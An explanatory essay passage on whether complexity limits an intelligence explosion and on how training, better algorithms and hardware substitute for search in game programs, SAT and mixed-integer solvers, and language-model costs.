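Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that people will create AI by an "extendible method", one that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. In 2012 Drew McDermott argued that if P and NP are different, no method is indefinitely extendible, which could limit how far AI systems can improve themselves.

McDermott defines such a method as one in which every round of improvement produces a program that can quickly solve all the problems up to a certain size in some NP-hard class, with the size rising steadily from round to round. Anyone with a large problem could then run the method for enough rounds and solve the problem with the resulting program. If the rounds are quick, the whole procedure is a fast method for an NP-hard problem, so P equals NP.

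Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied to McDermott the same year in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agreed that P and NP are probably different, but thought he had only ruled out programs that solve every problem of a given size, which people can't do either. They argued that an intelligence explosion requires only programs that greatly outperform people.

The reply seems right about Chalmers's conclusion. A program could improve for many rounds, and become far better than any person at most practical problems, while still failing on a few instances of every size. McDermott's argument shows that a self-improving system can't keep getting better at everything, including the worst instances of NP-hard problems, with modest resources. But it doesn't establish at what level of ability the improvement would stop.

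McDermott's premise is still unproved, although AI systems have recently proved a related result. In November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic showed that VP and VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication, are different. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), in Computational Complexity, calls this a major step but explains that the technique doesn't carry over to P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do things that such calculations can't. He considers P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) said that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. He based this on the pace of recent results, not on a known route to a proof. A proof would barely affect the dispute over McDermott's argument, because both sides already assume that P ≠ NP.

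### Naam's argument from difficulty

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made a less formal argument that does not depend on P and NP being different. He pointed out that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get larger. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard, because the running time of even the fastest and least accurate methods grows with the square of the problem's size. Naam suggested that designing a mind is probably similar. If its difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence required, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

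The 70% appears to be √2 divided by 2. Doubling the designers' ability multiplies the level they can reach by √2, and Naam compares the result with an AI of level 2. That comparison assumes that the original team, at level 1, could only design something of level 1, even though it had just built an AI of level 2.

Naam corrects this in a follow-up post that describes a reader's spreadsheet. In it, a designer of level 1 can create a system of level 2. In almost every version where difficulty rises faster than intelligence, growth levels off. The result depends on whether each new system must be designed from scratch. Suppose every round takes the same time, a designer's output is proportional to its intelligence, and a design of level N takes work proportional to N².

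| System | Each design starts from scratch | Each design builds on the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 4.41 |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 5.72 |
| Later systems | approach 4 | gain about 1.5 per round |

If designers start from scratch, they spend more and more of each round repeating old work, and intelligence never exceeds 4. If they keep the old design and do only the additional work, intelligence rises steadily without limit. Under exponential difficulty, building on the last design also avoids a ceiling, but each round adds less than the one before. Neither version gives the runaway growth that Naam was arguing against, so his assumptions still support his main conclusion, but not a ceiling on intelligence.

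In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to Naam, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that an AI can't be limited to designing something less intelligent than itself, because it can copy itself. He also objects that Naam's model fixes the amount of computing, whereas a powerful system can obtain more if each doubling of intelligence takes more than the last.

Most of his reply concerns the inference from "this problem is hard" to "nobody will do much better on it". A searcher can often settle for an approximation. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, although finding the shortest one is far harder. A searcher can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that is bad at finding its way.

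Gwern also argues that constant factors matter and that complexity theory ignores them by design. One program may run thousands of times faster than another in the same complexity class. If running time grows with the square of the problem's size, a program that is 1,000 times faster can handle problems about 32 times as large in the same time, but if running time doubles with every added city, it can handle only ten more cities. Gwern's point is therefore a much stronger reply to Naam's squared difficulty than to his exponential one.

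Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. By the usual rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which would give it a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

Fortnow similarly wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) that AI and other advances had brought most of the good consequences people would expect if P equalled NP, while the formal question remained open.

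Gwern argues more convincingly than Naam about whether AI can become powerful. But he largely agrees with Naam about how much computation it takes to improve a very good solution, since he grants that the last fraction of a percentage point can take an enormous amount. A tour 0.0474% longer than the optimum is good enough for a delivery route, but someone trying to beat the record for that tour has to search within the remaining gap.

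### From whole classes to one instance

The best methods guaranteed to find the shortest tour of n cities still take roughly 2^n steps in the worst case. For 85,900 cities, that number has more than 25,000 digits. Yet researchers have found a tour of one set of 85,900 cities and proved that it is the shortest. This doesn't contradict complexity theory, because the 2^n guarantee covers every possible set of cities, and that set had structure that a program could exploit.

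The theorems about random problems have a similar limit, because they describe typical draws from a stated distribution as the problem's size goes to infinity. The NanoGPT speedrun is neither a random draw nor one of a family of growing problems, so Gamarnik's barrier may or may not have a counterpart there. Until someone shows that the speedrun's good solutions have the same kind of gap, the analogy is only a reason to watch for stalls.

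Some old problems have exact limits on how far their solutions can improve. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as a power of n, and computer scientists have searched for the lowest possible power since the late 1960s. OpenAI brought the power down to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that it can go no lower, so no future system will beat that record, however much is spent. But the proof covers only how the time grows for very large tables, and the number of steps needed for a table of a particular size may still be reduced.

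The idea of a fast method is meaningless for a single fixed instance, because there is always a short program that just prints the best solution. The difficulty is finding that program, and neither Håstad's theorem nor a proof that P and NP are different would establish how long that will take for one particular list of cities.

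## How far training and better algorithms replace search in games and solvers

For decades, researchers have tested chess programs against the same opponents and general-purpose solvers on the same problems, and many of the old programs still run. Researchers can therefore give an old and a new program the same task and measure the computing resources each uses to finish it.

### How a network guides tree search

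A game program looks ahead through a tree of possible positions, called nodes. If every position allows 30 legal moves, there are 810,000 possible sequences for the next four moves. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on speed, examining more than 100 million positions a second, but it also used hand-written rules to skip some branches.

As Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) explain in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, the Go program AlphaGo used two trained neural networks to guide its search. A policy network proposed promising moves, and a value network judged how good the resulting positions were. If a policy network narrows 30 possible moves to three at each turn, a search four moves deep has 81 lines to examine instead of 810,000. Real programs don't discard the other moves, but they spend little time on them. AlphaGo examined orders of magnitude fewer positions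 than the chess program Deep Blue, although Go is more complex than chess.

Its successor AlphaZero uses search to train the network as well as to play. The program picks better moves with search than the network does alone, so it plays games against itself with search and trains the network on them. The network learns to pick moves immediately that previously required a search, so training does some of the search in advance.

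### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training and rated the snapshots by playing them against one another.

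On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15. At that rate, if the network stays the same size, roughly 200 times more training reduces a 512-node search to a single node. Further training can't replace any more search, because at one node the program already plays the network's first choice.

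Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that training compute and test-time compute substituted for each other so easily. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Harder versions of the game still need more training compute. The amount needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, so a 9×9 board needs about 2,400 times as much as a 5×5 board.

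Hex may also be an unusually favourable case. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, two games about lining up tokens. By their formula, a player with twice its opponent's training compute should score about 59% in those games, compared with 71% in Hex. They couldn't tell whether the games or the network designs caused the difference. Training might also replace search at a different rate in those games.

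### When extra training pays for itself

The developer trains a program once, but the user has to run the search at every move. Suppose a Hex program has had 10^15 operations of training and searches 150 nodes per move. Evaluating a node in one of Jones's small networks takes about 500,000 operations, so each move takes 75 million. By Jones's exchange rate between training and search, a program with 10^16 operations of training can play equally well by searching 10 nodes, which takes 5 million operations per move.

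| Moves played | Total cost with less training | Total cost with more training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 1.75 × 10^15 | 10.05 × 10^15 |
| 100 million | 8.5 × 10^15 | 10.5 × 10^15 |
| 1 billion | 76 × 10^15 | 15 × 10^15 |

The costs are equal at about 129 million moves, or 4.3 million games if the program makes 30 moves in each. At this trade-off between training and search, a tenfold increase in training lowers the total cost if running the original system would cost more than about 9.6 times what it cost to train.

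Multiplying training compute by k divides the compute needed for use by k^1.18. A developer who can choose any amount of training therefore minimizes total compute by using 1.18 times as much for training as for use, or about 54% of the total. This holds until the search is down to one node, the minimum.

For someone who wants one better solution to one old problem, unlike someone who runs a game server, extra training is worthwhile only if the search would otherwise be enormous or if the same training also helps with other problems. Commercial AI systems get far more use. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, Google has reported that running models accounted for 60% of its energy use for machine learning between 2019 and 2021.

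### The exchange rate in language models

Recent work on language models gives a similar figure. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared groups of models trained with about 10^24 and 10^25 operations. To score 70% on GPQA-diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the group with less training needed 1.6 million tokens and the other needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, although the post gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated that cutting training compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much test-time compute.

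The match with Hex is loose because Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens and Jones counted operations. Developers who increase training compute usually enlarge the model too, so each token takes more computation. In Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model trained with ten times as much compute needs about 3.2 times as much computation to run. On that assumption, a 14-fold saving in tokens is only a 4.5-fold saving in computation. Developers can avoid this increase by training a smaller model on more data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), based on more than 100 models, recommends this whenever they expect heavy use of test-time compute.

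The groups also contained different models, so better training methods may explain part of the gap. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, offers a cleaner comparison because it tested one 32-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training. The model was given maths problems with deliberate errors in the suggested reasoning. Later versions needed less test-time compute to solve the same number of problems, but the results don't give a single rate at which training compute replaces test-time compute.

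The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models OpenAI released together, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service agents. Scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, so more search can't always make up for less training.

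Reinforcement learning, in which a language model practises on problems with answers that a program can check, seems to replace test-time compute at a much worse rate. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates from OpenAI's charts that ten times more of this training improves results only as much as about three times more test-time compute. On a mathematics contest, 100 times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

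If reinforcement learning made up all of the training cost, a tenfold increase in it would pay off only if using the model cost more than 13.5 times as much as the original training. Early increases were cheap because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the cost of earlier training adds only about 9% to the total. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, describes the data behind his estimate as thin.

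### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess programs have improved through better algorithms as well as faster computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. Hippke limited how many positions the program Stockfish 8 could examine, rated it against slower versions of itself and older programs, and converted the limits into the speeds of old processors.

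Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about 68 million instructions per second, slightly fewer than the 70 million that a 1994 Intel 486 desktop processor could execute. Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 specialised chess chips, and examined 200 million positions per second, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*. On a 75 MHz Pentium, a faster processor than the 486, Stockfish 8 examines about 6,200 positions per second. Deep Blue therefore examined more than 30,000 times as many positions per second as Stockfish 8 needs to play at a similar level.

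The saving in computing is harder to measure, because Deep Blue's chips could only play chess and the two systems did different amounts of work per position. Hippke estimated that modern software needed 100 to 1,000 times less computing than the best earlier programs for ordinary PCs, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. This somewhat overstates the saving, because Stockfish had a modern amount of memory throughout the test.

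The advantage shrank on the slowest machines, where no program could examine enough positions to play well. Guidance from a neural network didn't help there either. Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-style program, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old Pentium. A neural network reduces the number of positions a program must examine, but evaluating each one takes longer, especially without a graphics chip.

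Hippke also made the reverse comparison in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in that period, which was enough to close 30–50% of the Elo gap, depending on the rating list. The test used only fast games, so the ratio could differ at tournament speed. Hippke could not calculate a ratio for Rebel 6, a much older program, because it lost all 1,000 games.

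### Logic solvers from two decades

A SAT solver looks for a way to satisfy every clause of a logical formula at once, or proves that none exists. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem on a set of 200.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
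| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Any of the old solvers* | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Any of the new solvers* | 124 | 198 |

As a group, the new solvers on the old computer solved 124 problems, the same number as the old solvers on the new computer. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Compared individually, the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better.

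Better algorithms and faster computers also reinforced each other. Either one alone added 37 solved problems to the original 87, but together they added 111. A faster computer can help little without a better algorithm. Grasp, for example, solved only three more problems on the new computer.

The most important algorithmic advance was clause learning. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and records a new rule that excludes that combination. It can then skip every other part of the search that would fail for the same reason. On the 2019 computer, Donald Knuth's basic solver, which lacks clause learning, solved 4 problems, while his solver with clause learning solved 98. Simplifying the formulas first raised these figures to 45 and 104, so other improvements can provide part of the benefit.

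Fichte and colleagues left out problems that were too hard for the old solvers or too easy for the new ones, and a different selection could change the result. Developers had also tuned solvers on the same collection of problems, which probably favours the newer programs.

### Faster solutions and newly solvable problems

A solver can get faster on problems it could already solve without solving any new ones. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured gains in speed separately from gains in the number of problems solved. They studied linear programs, which maximise or minimise a weighted sum subject to linear limits, and mixed-integer programs, in which some of the quantities must also be whole numbers. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020 on the same modern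 computer.

| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test problems that both generations solved within a day | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Average speed-up from better algorithms on those problems | 9 | 50 |
| Average speed-up from hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Combined speed-up | 180 | 1,000 |

Given enough time and memory, the old solvers could solve every linear program in the test, so newer algorithms mostly reduced the computation these problems required. For mixed-integer programs, newer algorithms also made it practical to solve many more problems. Of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection, the new solvers could solve 149 that no old solver finished in a day, even on the modern computer, and typically took 104 seconds on each.

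A day divided by 104 seconds is about 830, but Koch and colleagues warn against calling this a speed-up, because the old solvers might have needed two days or a million years. Averaging solved and unsolved problems together can produce almost any figure, depending on the time limit and the penalty for failure. The new solvers look 37 times faster with a one-hour limit and every failure counted as an hour, and 335 times faster with a 24-hour limit. Heavier penalties for failure can raise the figure above 8,000.

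Giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of two let them solve only 14 more problems. Koch and colleagues describe a typical history in which a better algorithm first makes a problem solvable, then better algorithms and hardware both speed up solving it, and eventually only better hardware helps. One huge linear program was still unsolved when researchers published it in 2008. In 2009 a solver finished it in 139 days, and by the time of the study it took 16.5 hours.

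Much of the gain in mixed-integer programming came from searching less. A solver first ignores the requirement that some quantities be whole numbers, which gives an easier problem and a limit on how good any valid solution can be. It then splits the problem into branches, for example by requiring a quantity to be at most 3 in one branch and at least 4 in the other. If a branch's limit is no better than the best solution found so far, the solver discards that branch. Tighter limits and better early solutions let it discard more branches.

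On one problem, the number of branches examined fell from 687,056 to 915, and the newer solver and computer together were 13,700 times faster. On another, the number of branches fell by only about 60%, and the newer solver and computer together were 57 times faster. The old solvers finished two of the 339 problems without branching, and the new ones finished 25 that way.

### The cost of finding the better method

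These comparisons measure only the resources a finished program uses. The better methods took researchers and companies decades to develop, and neither Koch and colleagues nor Fichte and colleagues estimated the cost of that work. Suppose 100 specialists costing $200,000 a year each had worked on mixed-integer solvers for 20 years, for a total of $400 million. A 50-fold speed-up saves 98% of the cost of solving a problem, so the research would pay for itself once the new solvers had done work that would have cost about $408 million on the old ones. Thousands of users could share the research cost, but spending that much to save time on one problem would make no sense.

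This calculation doesn't cover the newly solvable problems, because the old solvers might never have finished them. For those problems, the research is as valuable as the answers.

Developers also tuned the newer solvers on public test collections, including the one that supplied the 149 newly solved problems. Some of the search for those solutions therefore happened during development, so a solution time of 104 seconds does not include all of it. A speedrun agent that has already seen the winning code has the same unfair advantage.

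Koch and colleagues found that each new idea helped a smaller share of problems than earlier ones had, although every release still brought significant improvements. Without a record of the research effort, it is unclear whether improvements also took more work.

In Hex, at least the computing part of the one-off effort is known. Jones's program learned nearly perfect play on a 9×9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card, without training on any human games. The three hours don't include the years of human research that produced AlphaZero, or Jones's own work on making it run efficiently on small boards.

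## What newer language models pay to match an old score

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, so outsiders can track how the price of reaching a given test score changes as new models appear. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking them. It measured how fast the price per token of matching well-known models' scores had fallen. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold each year. For other scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the most recent year, so it was less clear that they would last.

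A price per token can mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they use. If a model's price per token is a tenth of another's but it uses 20 times as many tokens, it costs twice as much to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the price of running a whole test. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then discarded every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how fast the price of achieving a given score fell.

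Part of this fall comes from sellers cutting their margins when competitors arrive and from chips getting cheaper, rather than from better models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of computing. To account for cheaper chips, they used an estimate that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. The factors in each column below multiply to give the total, apart from rounding.

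| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond (science) | Mock AIME (mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| From competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| From cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Remainder | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

On a third test, of software engineering, the total fall in price was 4.7-fold. That estimate rests on only 13 data points, so the true figure could be anything from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

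Gundlach and colleagues take the remainder, about threefold a year, as their estimate of progress in algorithms. This estimate depends heavily on which models they count. Across all open-weight models, the price of a GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. They think this is because many developers aim for speed or for other abilities. Selection probably contributes too, because the lowest price so far would still fall if prices only varied at random, just as the best result so far keeps improving in blind search. Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for someone who always switches to the best deal, but not for the typical model.

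The remainder also includes distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay sceptical of high estimates of algorithmic progress, attributes most of the savings in running models to distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists distillation and training small models for longer than usual among the reasons raw prices fall so much faster than efficiency improves. Both methods raise the cost of training to make each use cheaper. The low price of a distilled model doesn't show what it cost to build the larger model.

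### The price of a correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares language models by cost-of-pass, the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. For example, a small model might cost one cent per attempt, while a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, might cost 50 cents.

| | Chance on an easy question | Cost-of-pass | Chance on a hard question | Cost-of-pass |
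| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 80% | 1.25 cents | 0.1% | $10 |
| Reasoning model | 99% | 51 cents | 25% | $2 |

The small model is about 40 times cheaper on the easy question and five times more expensive on the hard one. Erol and colleagues found in practice that small models lowered the cost of basic tasks, but complex tasks required reasoning models. Because the cost-of-pass is infinite if no model succeeds, they also calculate a "frontier" cost-of-pass, which is the lowest cost from any model or a human expert. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

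Erol and colleagues also found that common ways of using more computation per question usually raise the cost-of-pass. For example, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and costs 10 cents per attempt, so a correct answer costs 17 cents on average. Taking the majority of five independent answers raises accuracy to 68%, but a correct answer then costs 73 cents. Voting may still be worth the money when nobody can check the answers. For an old problem with a scoring rule, it makes more sense to test each attempt and stop at the first success.

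### Solving the same problems for less, or solving more problems

Newer models can also reach an old score with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about an Epoch AI analysis, compares two OpenAI models on university-level mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens at a high effort setting to get about 27% right. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score at a low setting with 5 million. If each GPT-5.2 token cost three times as much as an o4-mini token, GPT-5.2 would still reach that score for slightly more than a third of the cost.

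A model that can solve more problems will match an old score more cheaply even if it is no better at the problems both models can solve, so a lower cost doesn't necessarily mean a gain in efficiency. Suppose an old model can solve 30% of the questions on a test and a new one can solve 60%, including all of the old model's. As in the apple-picking model, each extra dollar spent on either one solves about 10% of the questions it can solve but hasn't yet.

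| Score to match | Old model | New model | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $4.05 | $1.82 | 2.2-fold |
| 27% | $23.03 | $5.98 | 3.9-fold |
| 29% | $34.01 | $6.60 | 5.2-fold |

The new model is cheaper because it can earn the same score from a pool of twice as many questions. The saving is largest near the old model's limit, where the old model has to solve the last few questions it can. This may help explain why Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They suggest distillation and newer model designs as possible causes.

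Separating the two effects requires following individual tasks across models. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, did this with three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task in five benchmarks. The token limit per attempt ranged from 5 to 30 million, depending on the benchmark, and each attempt could submit up to 999 answers. They also reused results from ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

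A model's reach is the share of tasks it solved at least twice. For those tasks, efficiency is measured by the number of output tokens used to find a solution, and reliability by the share of attempts that succeeded. The table shows where newer models showed a statistically significant improvement.

| Benchmark | Reach | Efficiency | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking puzzles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
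| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | Yes | No | Yes |
| HealthBench (medicine) | Yes | Yes | No |

Harder tasks usually take more tokens, so a new model that solves them can look inefficient. But when McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve, the four benchmarks with efficiency gains gave similar results.

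The evidence that newer models improve mainly through reach and reliability is that these gains appear on more benchmarks than reductions in token use do. The sizes of the two kinds of improvement can't be compared, because one is measured in the share of tasks solved and the other in tokens. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems.

Reliability, as McFadyen and colleagues define it, also has a large effect on how many tokens a search uses. Suppose a successful attempt uses 1 million tokens and a failed one uses its whole budget of 10 million. If 20% of attempts succeed, a searcher fails four times on average before the first success and uses 41 million tokens. If 80% succeed, the average is 3.5 million, about one-twelfth as many, although successful attempts are no shorter. The paper's results therefore suggest that newer models often find solutions to old problems with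 much less search, even where its efficiency measure shows no gain.

Feedback can matter as much as a larger budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers raised models' scores by 25 percentage points over their first answers when they were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they weren't. Models can get this feedback automatically on old problems that have a fixed scoring rule.

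### Why the long cyberattacks look different

Folkerts and colleagues, by contrast, saw probable gains in both efficiency and depth on long simulated cyberattacks. McFadyen and colleagues reuse data from one of these, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones. Five models released between September 2025 and April 2026 each made five attempts with up to 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress early in the attack. The newest, Mythos Preview, completed most of the steps on average before levelling off. The other three were still improving when they ran out of tokens.

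The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. McFadyen and colleagues found one of their clearest efficiency gains on the hacking puzzles, where reach and reliability also improved. Efficiency gains were missing in mathematics and expert knowledge, which the simulated attacks don't test. They also left The Last Ones out of their comparison of reach, efficiency and reliability because it is a single task.

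Scoring explains some of the remaining difference. A long attack earns credit for each step, so a model can use tokens saved on early steps to complete later ones. With 100 million tokens, a model that uses 10 million per step completes 10 steps, while efficiency alone takes a model that uses 5 million per step to 20. The same saving wouldn't change the score on a short task that a model either solves or fails, with far more tokens available than it needs. Work on an old optimisation problem is more like the long attack, because a searcher can always spend leftover money on another improvement. Lower token use should therefore lead to better solutions to such problems as well as cheaper ones.

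### Cheaper old scores and larger bills

While the price of a fixed score falls, the best available model keeps getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. They explain this with an example: if computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next percentage point takes 100 times as much of it, the new top score costs ten times as much as the old one.

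The extra spending explains much more of the progress on GPQA than on the mathematics test. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, the GPQA scores of the best-value models rose only about half as fast. On the mathematics test, models that cost $0.10 to run matched the scores of $1.00 models within about three months.

Matching an old score was still getting cheaper in 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), published in August, describes models that cost a fifth as much per token as the leading ones and match the previous quarter's leaders on most professional work. Token budgets for reaching the highest scores have grown quickly. Testers originally allowed about 100,000 tokens for each FrontierMath problem and later about a million. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million, and the last tenfold increase raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench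 Pro, however, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

These bills don't directly measure the cost of setting the next record. Gundlach and colleagues report the cost of running the best model, which may be more than the cost of narrowly beating the previous best score. Buyers may also use more computation simply because it has become cheaper.

### Training compute for an old capability

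A model's price also leaves out most of the resources needed to create its capability. Researchers measure these by the training compute a developer needs to match the performance of earlier models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an early finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image recognition system, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. This is a 44-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year.

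Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a similar estimate for language models. No single test covers both weak and strong models well, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability C grows with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

In this model, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's rise with compute alone would take about six times as much compute, or e^(0.297/0.168). A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before.

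The figure is very uncertain because a small change in k has a large effect. The savings are about fivefold a year for the first Llama family, about fourfold for the second, and 20-fold for the third. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50.

Company data give some support to the idea that training compute explains only part of recent progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text before it practises tasks by reinforcement learning. Lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also compared loss with a capability score similar to Ho and colleagues'. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports these values for OpenAI's models:

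| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The base models behind o1 and o3 were hardly better than GPT-4o's and clearly worse than GPT-4.5's, but the finished models scored higher than both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Their extra capability took compute for reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also usually write far more tokens per answer.

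Total training compute is a better measure where companies disclose it. The same news report says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. A second report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, adds that these include some models that advanced the frontier. In it, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. But Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute, as a reply to backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*.

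Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less total compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year of progress at the frontier.

### Savings that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute for small and large models. They warn that this may be wrong and that they had too little data to check it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates how the savings could grow with model size using mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts for each token. In his invented figures, this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations, saving 9% of the compute,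 and four times as efficient at 10^25, saving 75%.

Using price data, Gundlach and colleagues found that among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts designs gave the best value at higher GPQA scores, while conventional designs remained cheapest at the lowest ones. They suggest this is because each part of a mixture has to be large enough to be useful. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the mixture models were also newer and had other improvements.

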